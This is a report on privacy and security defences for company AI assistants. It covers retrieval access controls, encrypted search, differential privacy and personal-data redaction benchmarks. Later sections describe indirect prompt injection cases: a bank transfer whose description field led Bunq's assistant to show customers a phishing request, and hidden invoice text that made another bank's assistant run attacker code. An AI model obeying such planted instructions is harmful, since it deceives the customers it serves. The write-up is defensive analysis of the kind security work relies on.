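Chen and colleagues worked with small models in a laboratory and acknowledge that they did not cover the full range of access controls. A strict permission check should limit the damage considerably, because the model would receive only documents that the person asking is already allowed to read. A service that answers outsiders from confidential records does not have this protection, so its operator would have to rely on knowing who trained the model and whether anyone has altered it since.

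### What encryption protects

Encryption is meant to keep documents from a different reader, the company that hosts them. Many businesses keep their collections on a cloud provider's servers, where the provider's staff or an intruder might read them. Mu and colleagues describe attacks that reconstruct much of the original wording from the numerical representations used for search, so these need protection as well as the text.

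Ordinary encryption makes searching difficult because the server cannot compare encrypted passages. Homomorphic encryption lets the server calculate on encrypted data, so it can find the best matches without learning what they contain. *PRAG* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this with both documents and questions encrypted. In a test on 100,000 items, its faster mode found the ten best matches in just under 1.3 seconds. The slower mode, in which the user's computer helps with the ranking, took about 7.9 seconds.

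Recall, the share of the right items that the search found, was 72% in the faster mode and 74% in the slower one. That might be too low for an employee looking for every contract with a certain clause. The calculations are approximate, and a small error can change the order of two passages with similar scores. *GoldenRetriever* (2026) describes another encrypted search system and reports that it reconstructed documents perfectly in the paper's own tests but needed much more computation than unencrypted search.

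To avoid searching encrypted text, Zhou and colleagues' system decrypts a user's documents after an identity check and then searches them normally. The security proof assumes that special hardware protects the keys. Encrypting each user's documents separately also fits poorly with a shared index, which most companies want from an assistant.

None of this controls what an authorised user learns. The model in an ordinary RAG system can only answer from readable text, so somebody has to decrypt the passages first. After that, an instruction hidden in a passage works as well as it would have without encryption.

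### What differential privacy protects

Differential privacy adds carefully measured randomness so that a system's output would be almost equally likely whether or not any one record was in the collection. It therefore addresses membership inference directly. Zhang (2026), in *From One Query to Many*, gives the formal definition for a system M and two collections, D and D′, that differ by one record. For every set S of possible outputs:

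Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and smaller values are stricter. δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure. If δ is negligible and the attacker starts with even odds, a guess about whether the record is present can be right at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε) of the time. This limit is 73% at ε = 1. At ε = 10, a value several RAG papers use, it is 99.995%, so almost no protection is guaranteed.

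Strict settings can ruin the answers, though. *Private Retrieval Augmented Generation via Random Projection* (2026) reports a test on Enron emails with GPT-2, a very old model. Without protection, the system leaked 13 items. The paper measures the quality of the text by perplexity, where lower is better. One differentially private method produced these results:

| Setting | Items leaked | Perplexity |
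|---|---|---|
| Retrieval without protection | 13 | 2.87 |
| ε = 1 | 0 | 42.17 |
| ε = 5 | 0 | 4.22 |
| ε = 10 | 0 | 2.96 |
| ε = 20 | 2 | 2.83 |
| No retrieval at all | 0 | 3.31 |

At ε = 1 and ε = 5, the company would have done better to switch retrieval off. At ε = 10, the method stopped every leak in this test with little loss in performance, despite the weak guarantee. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one attack, and a cleverer one might succeed.

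Zhang's main complaint is that researchers often state ε for a single answer. Privacy losses add up across answers, so a hundred answers at ε = 10 may have a combined ε of up to 1,000. Most methods also set ε per document rather than per person, so protection at ε = 10 guarantees only ε = 200 for a patient with twenty records.

Showing sources removes the guarantee entirely, because displaying a document proves that it is in the collection. This conflicts with the usual advice on RAG, since Bodea and colleagues list source citation among the protections against leaks in answers. A company probably has to choose between letting users verify an answer and hiding which records it came from.

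One way to stop the privacy losses from accumulating is to make a synthetic copy of the collection. Software generates new documents from the originals under differential privacy, and the assistant then searches only the copy. ε stays the same however many questions users ask. *Differentially Private Synthetic Text Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (2025) introduces one such method and compares it with adding randomness to each answer. The two were about equally accurate for a single question. With the total ε fixed, the synthetic copy kept its accuracy as the number of questions grew, while the other method became much less accurate. But the copy worked poorly for questions about rare topics.

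### Choosing between them

Companies can reduce what any leak exposes by removing personal data before indexing. The other defences differ mainly in whom they keep out.

| Defence | What it guarantees | What it leaves open | Cost in accuracy or speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission check on all participants before retrieval | Text that a participant may not read stays out of the input, if the lists are right | False documents; conclusions drawn from permitted text | Bhatt and colleagues measured none; answers lose restricted material |
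| Encrypted search | The host cannot read documents or questions | Leaks to authorised users; hidden instructions after decryption | Li and colleagues: 1.3 or 7.9 seconds per search, with 72% or 74% recall |
| Differential privacy for each answer | A limit on what one answer reveals about one document | Long series of questions; people with many records; displayed sources | Text worse than without retrieval at strict settings in the Enron test |
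| Differentially private synthetic copy | The same limit for any number of questions | People with many records; any later use of the original files | Poorer answers on rare topics |

For an assistant that serves employees, the permission check looks like the place to start, because it is the only one of the four measures that directly prevents a colleague from receiving the wrong file, and ordinary software can enforce it. Encryption is worth adding if the company does not trust its host. None of the four controls who can add documents, which a defence against poisoning has to do.

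Differential privacy suits questions whose answers appear in many documents. Mu and colleagues report that one method worked well where at least 100 documents contained the same information, as medical records might for a common treatment. An employee who asks about the penalty clause in a particular contract needs a fact that may appear in only one document, and differential privacy is designed to hide such facts.

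## Finding and removing personal data: the RedactionBench and REDACT tests

Companies try to remove personal data from text before they index it, send it to a language model or store it in a log, because a model cannot leak data it never received. This works only if software can find that data, and two benchmarks from June 2026, REDACT and RedactionBench, show how much current detectors miss.

### From raw text to masked text

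*Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical pipeline, using the example of a service that turns CVs into candidate profiles. When a CV arrives, one or more detectors mark the parts of the text that look personal. The software merges overlapping marks and replaces each marked value with a placeholder such as PERSON_1. The masked text then goes to the language model, the logs and the company's debugging records. The service can restore the real values in the model's answer.

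A repeated value gets the same placeholder each time, so the model can still tell the applicant from the person giving a reference. An agent would need to run this pipeline several times in one task, because each tool call can bring in new text.

The simplest detectors use fixed patterns called regular expressions. A pattern describes the shape of a value, such as the groups of three, two and four digits in a US social security number. Patterns are fast and predictable, but they cannot find an unfamiliar name, because names have no fixed shape.

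Named-entity models are usually small models trained to label the people, places and organisations in a sentence. They can recognise a name from the words around it. Presidio, a free tool from Microsoft, combines such a model with pattern matching.

Large language models can use more of the context, which helps with words like "Jordan" that may be a person or a country (Garza, Kotal and colleagues, 2025, *PRvL*). The *PRvL* study trained several open models to write out a masked copy of a text. The best found 98.1% of the personal data in a synthetic test set, about the same as an ordinary named-entity model (98.2%), but it masked harmless text by mistake less often. A model that rewrites text can also introduce errors. In one example, a model added a name placeholder to a sentence that had contained no name.

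### How personal data gets through

The pipeline has to protect the people in the records from anyone who gets the masked text, such as a model provider, a researcher or a thief. These readers may have plenty of time to study it and may have access to other information about the same people.

The obvious way for redaction to fail is to miss personal data, especially when it appears in an unusual form. A record may contain only initials or the last four digits of an account number, or a scanner may have misread a letter as a digit. Even text without an identifier, such as "the only female surgeon at the island's hospital", could identify someone as surely as her name.

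The detector is another risk because it has to read the unmasked text, so a company that uses an outside detection service discloses its records to that service. Garza and colleagues therefore recommend open models that a company can run on its own machines. They wrongly list Presidio among the closed outside services. It is open source, and Yashwant and colleagues ran it on an ordinary workstation.

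A language-model detector could also be vulnerable to indirect prompt injection, such as an instruction in a record to leave everything unmasked. Patterns don't have this weakness because they can't follow instructions. Neither benchmark tests for it, so a high score on either is no evidence that a detector would resist such an attack. A sensible precaution is to run patterns as well and let the language model add to their redactions but never remove any. Names would still be at risk because the patterns don't find them.

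### Recall, precision and F1

Recall is the share of the items that should have been found that a detector did find. Precision is the share of the items it marked that really were personal data. F1 combines the two into one number:

Recall = items correctly marked ÷ all personal items in the text

Precision = items correctly marked ÷ all items marked

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

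Suppose a company masks 1,000,000 records with three identifiers in each. At 99% recall, the detector leaves 30,000 of the 3,000,000 identifiers exposed. If the misses are independent, they affect about 29,700 different records.

F1 can hide the size of this problem. A detector with 99% recall and 95% precision has an F1 of 0.97. One with 95% recall and 99% precision has the same F1 but exposes 150,000 identifiers instead of 30,000. The first detector is clearly better for a company that wants to publish its records, even though it masks more harmless text.

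All three measures also normally give every item equal weight. A missed diagnosis counts the same as a missed city.

### REDACT: which kinds of personal data detectors miss

In *REDACT*, Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) aim to show what a single score leaves out. They work at ServiceNow, which sells workflow software to companies, but none of the detectors they tested is a ServiceNow product.

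A language model wrote 13,427 records, including emails, support tickets and log entries, in 25 languages. The records contain 324,078 marked items of 51 types, all of them invented. The researchers varied nine features, such as language, length and subject. Covering every combination would have taken almost 11 million records, so they aimed to include every pair of values at least once and covered 98.2% of the pairs.

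They then ran five detectors on a sample of 1,000 records, 40 in each language. For the main F1 score, a detection counted as correct if it overlapped the right item and had the right type. The exact score also required the detection to start and end in the right place.

| Detector | Kind | F1, overlapping marks | F1, exact marks | Recall on the most sensitive data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | Patterns and a named-entity model | 0.195 | 0.145 | 0.07 |
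| GLiNER | Named-entity model | 0.320 | 0.293 | 0.42 |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | Model trained to label personal data | 0.512 | 0.171 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1 | Large language model | 0.597 | 0.558 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Large language model | 0.636 | 0.602 | 0.77 |

The last column covers the most sensitive items: religion, ethnicity, health, sexual orientation, political party, trade union membership, criminal offences and dates of birth. Presidio found only 7% of these, compared with 23% of the least sensitive items, such as cities and job titles. Pattern matching works poorly for most of this material because people write about illness or faith in ordinary words. The other four detectors did better on the most sensitive group than on either of the two less sensitive groups.

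The language models' lead may be smaller on real records because, as Vats and colleagues warn, generated text may mention religion or illness unusually clearly. The Privacy Filter's score of 0.57 also overstates its performance, since much of that score came from broad labels for account numbers and other identifiers, and the filter still had trouble with categories such as religion. Its low exact score suggests that it often misjudged where an item began or ended, which could leave part of a name visible.

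The boundary of the sensitive group is uncertain. Two people checked 510 items and agreed with the benchmark's sensitivity label 90.5% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, was only 0.25, where 1 would be perfect.

Vats and colleagues also recorded whether each item appeared in full. Presidio found 23% of complete items but only 2% of partial ones, such as "J. Smith". GPT-4.1 found 78% of the partial items and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 84%. Detecting partial items would matter in customer-service records, where people often give only part of a number to confirm who they are.

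A third group, "obfuscated" items, is harder to interpret. It includes text garbled in scanning, which a detector should catch, but also placeholders such as "[NAME]", which a detector can safely ignore because someone has already removed the data.

Even the best detector missed 23% of the most sensitive items. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also normally run on servers outside the customer's control, so a company would have to share the personal data before it could be redacted. Newer models may find more, but a company would still have to share its data with any model it cannot run itself.

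### RedactionBench: what a document ought to hide

*RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) bases its test on contextual integrity, a concept used in philosophy and law. It holds that a disclosure is wrong when it breaks the expectations of the setting in which someone shared the information. For example, a phone number is harmless in a public directory but may be harmful in a medical record. The researchers work for A10 Networks, which sells network-security products.

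The benchmark has 200 documents, from tax forms and discharge summaries to computer logs. Of these, 101 are based on real documents and the other 99 are generated. Some items are labeled mandatory, meaning a detector should always mask them, and others contextual, meaning reasonable people could decide either way. Everything else should stay visible.

The R-Score measures how well a detector follows these labels:

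R-Score = mandatory items covered ÷ (number of mandatory items + penalties for partly masked contextual items + penalties for masking harmless text)

For example, a document has ten mandatory items. A detector masks eight completely, masks half of another and misses one, so it has covered 8.5. It also masks 60% of a contextual item, and the 40% left visible adds a penalty of 0.4. It masks parts of two harmless phrases, which adds a penalty of 1 for each. The R-Score is 8.5 ÷ (10 + 0.4 + 2), or about 0.69.

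The detector would have avoided the 0.4 penalty by masking all of the contextual item or none of it. Masking all the text between two items carries a penalty of 2 instead of 1, so a detector cannot score well by masking a whole page.

Brynjólfsson and colleagues tested 35 models. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best mean score, 0.71, followed by GPT-5.4 with 0.66. The much smaller OpenAI Privacy Filter scored 0.58, and the best GLiNER model scored 0.47. Scores varied widely by type of document. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.90 on everyday business documents such as pay stubs and shipping labels, but only 0.44 on computer logs.

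To check their labels, the researchers asked 85 people in the US, all with at least a bachelor's degree, to mask parts of ordinary documents. The participants masked 89.4% of the mandatory items and 47.7% of the contextual items, and left 94.1% of the harmless text unmasked. Some people masked nearly all of the contextual items and others hardly any, which supports the decision to accept either choice for those items.

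On 48 of these documents, GPT-5.4 scored 0.81 and the participants' majority decisions scored 0.77. This does not show that the model is better than a professional, because the participants were not experts and their decisions changed when the researchers showed them documents that already had some masking. Qwen3.5, a large model with downloadable weights, scored 0.80. This result is more useful to companies with confidential records, because those with enough computing power could run the model without sending the records to anyone.

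### Why the scores are not comparable

REDACT measures whether a detector finds every item that belongs to a fixed list of types and labels each one with the correct type. If the detector labels a person's name as a company, Vats and colleagues count an error, even though masking the name would still have protected the person. In RedactionBench, Brynjólfsson and colleagues ignore the type and check only which characters the detector hid.

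The two tests also treat doubtful items differently. In REDACT, a city or a job title is an item to find. In RedactionBench it may be contextual, and a detector is then not penalized for leaving it visible. A detector could therefore earn a perfect R-Score on a document and still leave a combination of details that identifies someone. Brynjólfsson and colleagues list this as a problem for future versions to address.

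The OpenAI Privacy Filter scored 0.51 on REDACT and 0.58 on RedactionBench, but the higher score doesn't mean it did better on RedactionBench. Large language models came first on both tests, which is decent evidence that they are currently the strongest detectors. To choose between two products, an operator has to decide which kind of mistake matters more. REDACT is more informative for a company that has records in many languages or needs to find every mention of health or religion. RedactionBench gives a better idea of how usable the masked documents will be.

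### Speed and over-redaction

Neither benchmark measures how much a detector slows down a live service. Yashwant and colleagues at the staffing company ManpowerGroup measured this in November 2026 on 100 short synthetic CVs. The CVs contained 900 personal items to remove and 600 business terms, such as skills and employers, to keep.

Pattern matching alone took a median of 0.20 milliseconds per CV and caught 88.9% of the personal items. It missed all 100 names of people giving references, but caught the applicants' names because every design also searched for the applicant's name, which the company already knew.

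Presidio took 37.6 milliseconds. A hybrid design that used Presidio for names and pattern matching for everything else took 30.2 milliseconds, and a lighter hybrid that called the underlying named-entity model directly took 13.5. All three caught everything. The language model that would receive the CV took a median of 9,120 milliseconds to answer, so even the slowest design added only 0.4% to the wait, which makes speed a weak reason to rely on patterns alone.

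None of the four designs masked a business term, but this depended on a list of exceptions. The researchers wrote the list for these CVs because the named-entity model tended to mistake the "jack" in "pallet jack" for a person, and another company would have to write its own.

Presidio's 100% here and its 7% in REDACT are both correct, and the gap shows how much a result depends on the test. The CVs were in English and shared one layout, and the references used only five different names. Yashwant and colleagues had also added patterns for addresses, postcodes and birth dates, and they did not test for health or religion. They say that the 100% applies only to these CVs and that they expect some misses on messy real text.

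### Who can still be identified after masking

Removing every name from a text may not stop people from being identified. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) cites an older estimate that postcode, gender and date of birth together single out about 87% of people in the US. Language models that can search the web make this a problem for ordinary prose as well as tables.

Wen and Li generated 822 interviews from public facts about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. They removed direct identifiers and asked language models with web search to name each interviewee. The five best configurations succeeded in 47–48% of cases.

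They then used Presidio to mask the remaining named entities in 143 of the interviews. This changed only 0.42% of the characters, because the revealing details were mostly ordinary phrases about a person's role, projects and career. The average success rate across 12 model configurations fell from 75% to 62%. In 85.3% of the interviews, at least one model still named the right person. Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download, reached 85.3% on its own, so a safeguard on a commercial service would not have prevented these identifications.

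The 85.3% is not an estimate of the risk to an average person, because Wen and Li chose the 143 interviews from those that at least one model had already solved, and everyone in them had sought some publicity. Among 1,250 real, anonymised interviews that Anthropic had published, they found likely matches for only 43 people, or 3.4%, and had no list of true identities to confirm the matches.

Wen and Li achieved stronger protection by replacing identifying facts with plausible false ones. This lowered the models' average success at identifying people to 34%, but it also made the interviews inaccurate. Telling the models not to identify anyone reduced success further, to 22%. In 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, however, its searches had already found it. An agent's logs could therefore contain an identity that its answer leaves out.

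A milder form of replacement swaps each name or number for an invented one of the same type, instead of a black box or a placeholder. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a large public collection of scanned documents, points out that this helps when the detector misses a real social security number, because a reader cannot tell it from the invented ones around it. *SurrogateShield* (2026) reports a small test of its own tool, in which a language model tried to recover the original values. The model recovered 1.5% of the values replaced with placeholders and none of those replaced with invented ones. The difference is small, and invented values would not have helped with the revealing phrases in Wen and Li's interviews.

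### What synthetic text can show about real records

Most of these results come from invented text because researchers can share it freely and know exactly which personal data they put in it. They can also change one feature at a time to find out what makes a detector fail. However, Vats and colleagues say they have not yet measured whether detectors rank in the same order on real data.

A study of Dutch medical notes suggests that they may not. Hellemans, Stroobants and colleagues (2026), in *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data*, tested detectors on synthetic notes and on real ones from Antwerp University Hospital. MedDeID is their own system. They measured recall as the share of identifying characters each detector found.

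| Detector | Recall on synthetic notes | Recall on real hospital notes |
|---|---|---|
| MedDeID, trained on synthetic notes | 99.8% | 96.1% |
| MedDeID, trained on this hospital's notes | 96.6% | 98.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, a small general language model | 90.9% | 84.2% |
| deidentify, an earlier Dutch model | 76.7% | 86.4% |

An operator who relied on the synthetic test would have chosen the wrong version of MedDeID for this hospital and preferred Qwen3-8B over the detector called deidentify. Two of the four detectors did worse on the synthetic notes, so those notes were not simply easier. Both versions of MedDeID probably did best on text that resembled their training data.

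Synthetic tests are still useful for ruling detectors out. A detector that cannot find mentions of a person's religion in REDACT's clear sentences is unlikely to find them in a hurried handwritten note. A good score is weaker evidence that a detector will work on real records, because these contain local abbreviations and mistakes that are missing from generated text.

### Checking a detector on an operator's own data

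The Antwerp study is also a good example of a published check on real data. Before training, the researchers set aside 300 notes from many departments. Two of the researchers, both physicians, marked the personal data independently and then settled their disagreements to produce a reference version. The team used this version to measure how much personal data the detector missed and how much harmless text it removed, which was 0.24% for the hospital-trained model.

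On their first attempt, the two physicians found 98.8% and 98.5% of the identifying text marked in the same reference. A company that uses a single checker will therefore probably miss some items and overestimate how well its detector works.

Even results on real data may not hold for documents from another source. When Hellemans and colleagues tested the hospital-trained model on 100 notes from a general practice, recall fell from 98.9% to 87.0%. The version trained on synthetic notes reached 90.3%. A bank should be similarly wary of applying a result from its loan files to its customer chats.

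The largest check they describe was an outside audit of Philter, a pattern-based system at the University of California, San Francisco. The university has used it to give more than 600 researchers access to over 130 million notes on 2.75 million patients. The auditors found no identifiers in the 17 categories other than dates. Philter shifts dates instead of deleting them, and the auditors estimated that this left fewer than 0.025% of patients at risk of re-identification, which would be under 700 people. Shifted dates can give clues because hospitals keep regular hours. For example, staff in Antwerp wrote 91% of the notes between Monday and Friday.

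Most operators will never commission an audit like that, but they can run a smaller one, separately from any data-protection assessment the law requires. Yashwant and colleagues recommend building a labelled set that resembles the company's own text. Before every change to the detector, the company would use this set to measure both the personal data the detector misses and the business terms it wrongly removes.

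The size of the test set limits what the operator can conclude. If a detector misses none of 300 randomly chosen identifiers, its true miss rate could still be about 1%, at 95% confidence. For the company with a million records, that would mean up to 30,000 exposed identifiers. To be equally confident of exposing no more than 300, the company would have to check about 30,000 identifiers and find no misses.

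## Bunq: a bank transfer that carried instructions to the bank's assistant

A banking assistant has to read its customer's transactions to be useful, and those records contain text written by strangers. In April 2026 the security firm Blue41 described how one such text could make the assistant at Bunq, a Dutch app-based bank with more than 20 million customers, act against the interests of the customer it was helping.

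Vissers and Van hamme (2026) report in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* that they sent a target account €0.02 with instructions in the description field. The instructions took effect only when the customer made an ordinary request to the assistant, such as asking to see recent transactions. The software then fetched the records, including the €0.02 transfer, and put them into the model's input. The model followed the instructions and showed the customer a phishing message that posed as the bank and asked them to confirm their identity again. The message could mention real transactions to seem more convincing.

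This is indirect prompt injection, as in EchoLeak, but the instructions arrived in a payment instead of an email. The attacker did not need access to the customer's phone.

On Hacker News, a forum for programmers, one reader doubted that the flaw was serious, because the customer must receive the money, ask about transactions and then click a link. tvissers (2026), apparently Vissers himself, agreed in *A €0.01 bank transfer could compromise a banking AI agent* that it was "not a one-click account takeover". But he pointed out that any question that makes the assistant fetch recent transactions would be enough, even if the customer doesn't ask about the suspicious transfer.

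### Who writes a transaction description

The person sending the money writes the description. The payment information standard from EACT, an association of European corporate treasurers, gives the sender 140 characters and requires every bank along the way to forward the text in full and unaltered. Companies need this because they use the text to match payments to invoices.

People were using the description field to send messages long before banks had AI assistants. In Australia, Commonwealth Bank (2020) found that more than 8,000 customers had received several small deposits within three months, often of less than a dollar, with potentially abusive messages in the descriptions. It later began to block such payments, and Banking Day reports that it stopped 100,000 in three months. A bank can block payments that its own customers send, but it has less control over transfers from other banks.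 Swear words are also much easier to recognise than instructions written to look like ordinary payment details.

The bank's database stores the description with the amount and the date. The banks established the amount and the date, but the description is only what the sender typed. A developer who thinks of the whole record as "our data" can easily miss this difference.

Bunq's assistant, Finn, consists of several agents. *How bunq handles 97% of support with Amazon Bedrock*, a post Kleppe co-wrote with staff of Amazon, Bunq's supplier, gives the example of a failed payment. One agent interprets the customer's question, another checks the transaction logs and a third suggests solutions. The Stack, in an article sponsored by Amazon's cloud business, describes a helper agent that searches a customer's accounts and passes only a short summary to the main agent. The main agent then has less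 text to read, but that text is no more trustworthy, because the helper has read the sender's words, which may have influenced its summary. Blue41 doesn't specify which version of Finn it tested.

### Why the customer would believe it

Bunq teaches its customers to distrust messages that arrive outside its app. In its *Anti-Fraud Guide*, the bank promises to raise security concerns and ask for private information, including the customer's security code, only in the app's support chat. N26, another app-based bank, tells customers it will announce any phone call through a message in its app.

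This is good advice against fake emails and calls, but it makes a false message inside the app more dangerous. Bunq (2025) reported that Finn handles about 97% of support activity, so customers using the chat they have learned to trust are mostly talking to the assistant. A request for identification there would pass the main check the bank has taught them to make.

Customers would still have had some clues. The guide warns that any link to a site other than Bunq's own is fraudulent and says that Bunq will never ask for login details, PINs or verification codes. The second statement is hard to reconcile with the promise to ask for a security code only in the chat, so a customer could reasonably be unsure what a genuine request looks like.

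Ordinary phishing has already hurt some of Bunq's customers. In June 2026 the Dutch financial regulator, the AFM, fined the bank €170,000 for responding too late to complaints from victims of online fraud (*Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete*, 2026). *Bunq beboet door AFM om late reactie op fraude* (Nieuws.nl, 2026) reports that the complaints came from seven customers, whom fraudsters had persuaded in 2023 and 2024 to share personal data. The case did not involve the assistant, but it shows that people fall for such requests even when the requests don't appear in the bank's own app.

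### Harm without payment powers

Blue41's attack compromised the integrity of the assistant's output by making it give the customer a false statement with the bank's authority behind it. The assistant did not have to move any money or send private data to the attacker. The details that made the message personal appeared only on the customer's own screen. Any theft would come later, if the customer followed the link and typed in their login details.

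The permission checks that protect company documents would not have helped, because customers are entitled to read all their own transactions. Willison's trifecta only partly applies. The assistant needed no way to send anything out, because the customer would have given the attacker the information.

Limiting an assistant to reading and answering is therefore safer than letting it act, but this risk remains. Vissers and Van hamme warn that the danger grows as the assistant is given more powers, and Finn has been given more. Kleppe told The Stack that the bank had excluded certain actions from an earlier version for safety, and that Finn "can now also carry out actions in your name". Asking the customer to confirm each payment on a separate screen would stop many unwanted transfers, but it would work less well if the assistant had already given the customer a false reason to approve the payment.

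### How strong the evidence is

Vissers and Van hamme don't report their success rate, how many attempts they needed, which model the assistant used, when the flaw was fixed, or whether anyone had used it against real customers. They do report that Bunq already had guardrails. In their illustration, a filter detects a crude attack with high confidence but has trouble telling a more careful one from normal transaction text.

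Everything known about the test comes from Blue41, which sells software that monitors agents and so has an interest in showing that filters are not enough. Bunq does not appear to have commented, and no independent confirmation seems to be public. By 11 June, the link to the post led only to Blue41's home page, according to readers on Hacker News. Blue41 later published a version that mentions only "a leading European bank" and gives the sum as €0.01 in one place and €0.02 in another. The missing name is only weak evidence against the account, since few banks would want this kind of publicity.

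A second case makes Blue41's account more believable. Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes a security firm's test of the assistant at its own business bank, which is not named. The firm hid text in a PDF invoice. When a customer uploaded the invoice and asked the assistant to add the payee, the assistant's answer made the customer's browser run the attacker's code in their logged-in session.

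A filter blocked some of Positive Security's attempts but missed others, and the bank's website treated part of the assistant's answer as web code instead of displaying it as plain text. The website also lacked a common browser setting that restricts where code may come from. According to the firm, the bank's extra identity check was then the only remaining protection against theft. In its demonstration, the firm only read the logged-in user's email address.

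The firm also used the references of two one-cent transfers to get its code to run. This is weaker evidence than the invoice, because the tester's own question to the assistant repeated some of the hidden instructions. The bank at first thought the flaw could not be used against other customers, but it fixed the flaw on 15 July, two days after the report.

The repair made the website show the assistant's answers as plain text, with almost no loss of usefulness. It would not have solved Bunq's problem, because plain text can still contain a false message.

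Other assistants may be harder to fool. In a controlled test, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (*GreyZone*, 2026) used four automated attack tools on an open-source banking assistant. The tools hid instructions in invoice fields to redirect a payment, and all 12 runs failed. The researchers caution that such a result does not show that an assistant is secure, since a better attack might have worked.

Criminals have started to try this kind of attack through web pages. Security Affairs' *Hidden Web Prompts Trick AI Agents Into Sending Money* reports live pages with hidden instructions intended to make AI coding assistants pay for a fake service. There is no known case of criminals doing it through a bank transfer. This may be because a transfer comes from an account in somebody's name, although fraudsters often use other people's accounts.

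### What each remedy would cost

Blue41 and Bunq discussed four kinds of fix: showing the model fewer untrusted fields, separating data from instructions, restricting links, and monitoring the assistant for unusual answers. Vissers and Van hamme write that the measures Bunq adopted resolved the flaw, but don't say which measures those were. Willison complained about this omission in the Hacker News discussion.

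All four follow from a general requirement to treat as untrusted every field that another party can set, even when it comes from the bank's own database. This covers payment descriptions, merchant details, support messages, uploaded documents and notes in customer files. A bank would have to record the author of each field, because where a field is stored doesn't show who wrote it.

| Remedy | What could still go wrong | Cost to the assistant's usefulness |
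|---|---|---|
| Withhold descriptions unless the question needs them | Attacks through questions that do need them | Small for balances and totals; large for finding a payment by its purpose |
| Mark descriptions as data, not instructions | The model may ignore the marking | Almost none |
| Allow links only to the bank's own pages | False messages without a link | No links to shops, airlines or other outside sites |
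| Forbid the assistant to ask for login details | Other false statements | Customers must identify themselves on a separate screen |
| Monitor answers for unusual behaviour | An alarm may come after the customer has read the message | Little, unless false alarms block good answers |

Withholding descriptions is the most reliable of these, but how much it limits the assistant depends on what customers ask. According to Bunq, the most common question is "How much did I spend on groceries this month?" For card payments, the bank may be able to answer from the type of shop. But if a flatmate repaid half of the grocery bill by transfer, only the description would show what the money was for.

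Some readers on Hacker News suggested a compromise in which ordinary software copies the descriptions onto the customer's screen and the model never reads them. Customers could still list their transactions in full, but the assistant could not search or sort them by description. To restore some of that ability, the bank could have a separate model read each description and choose a category from a fixed list. If hijacked, that model could mislabel a payment but could not write to the customer.

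Marking descriptions as data is easy, but Ye and colleagues' experiments give little reason to rely on it. Restricting links is more promising because ordinary software can enforce it as a hard limit. The restriction would limit a support assistant only slightly, but it would limit Finn more, since Bunq also promotes Finn for travel recommendations.

The rule about login details is harder to enforce, because software cannot recognise every way of asking for them. The rule would work better if Bunq also told customers that it never asks for a security code in the chat, so that they would suspect any such request. Bunq would then have to change its guide.

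Another option is to clean the text before the model reads it. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports a test of a "sanitizer" that does this to the results of an agent's tool calls. The test did not focus on banking, and the models it used are now old.

| Model | Attack success rate, without and with cleaning | Tasks completed under attack, without and with cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.5% → 16.3% | 68.8% → 63.4% |
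| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.6% → 9.4% | 96.4% → 79.2% |

Cleaning stopped most of the attacks, but it lowered one model's task completion rate by about 5 percentage points and the other's by about 17. Even the lower attack success rate, 9.4%, would probably be far too high for a bank with millions of customers to rely on cleaning alone.

As a remedy, Blue41 sells monitoring software that learns how an assistant normally behaves and looks for departures, such as a link to an outside site or an answer that omits information it would usually include. This could help a bank discover an attack that nobody had foreseen. But to protect the first customer targeted with a false message, the software would have to check each answer before it appears and hold back suspicious ones.

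## Customers' own agents inside US bank accounts, autumn 2026

In autumn 2026, large US banks had to deal with agents they had neither built nor approved, because customers had given personal agents their account passwords. Bunq, by contrast, had chosen its own assistant and could repair it.

Bank of America, Capital One, NatWest, ING, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and New Zealand's ASB had already raised a related worry on 22 September, when they published principles for "agentic commerce", in which agents choose products and pay for them. *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026), a Reuters story in the Express Tribune, summarises their report. The banks said customers were enthusiastic about such agents but feared that one might buy the wrong thing, spend too much or lose their money to a scam. The banks also warned of agents that type customers'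 card details directly into websites or steer people towards payment methods with weaker protection.

The six wanted agents to disclose their involvement in a purchase, and customers and shops to be free to choose which AI services they use. They also asked for an auditable record of what the customer requested and authorized, and of what happened before and after payment, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026). Pizzolato (2026) points out in *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?* that other payment companies were already pressing ahead with the technology.

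On 13 October, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors that letting in "just any outside agent" was too risky for the bank and its clients. *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (Hong, 2026) reports that the bank was blocking such agents from logging in to customer accounts or acting on them. Nine days later, Axios reported in *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) that major US banks were detecting unapproved agents inside customers' accounts. Morgan Stanley had begun to block outside agents, and Bank of America and Citi were restricting them.

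By 28 October, Bank of America had emailed its customers about "Protecting your finances in the AI World". Slashdot's *Bank of America Kindly Asks That You Don't Share Your Password* (2026) quotes the bank's advice never to share a username and password with another person or an outside service, including an AI tool.

### What the banks saw and what they feared

Mills relies mostly on unnamed people at banks and in the industry. They said that in most cases customers had willingly given an agent their login, which breaks most banks' rules. They also said some banks had tracked agents that phoned call centres or seemed to act without the user's instructions. The claim about agents acting without instructions is weaker, because the same sources said many banks cannot tell whether a customer directed an agent.

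Morgan Stanley said on the record that it had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". This doesn't necessarily contradict the other reports, since an agent that a customer has let in may lack the bank's approval without being rogue.

Bank executives feared what an agent with a login might do, especially if the customer had allowed it to make purchases or move money. They called the situation horrifying, and some banks were planning how to secure accounts and restore customers' access after a disaster. But neither Mills nor Hong describes a customer who lost money through a personal agent, and no such loss appears to be on the public record.

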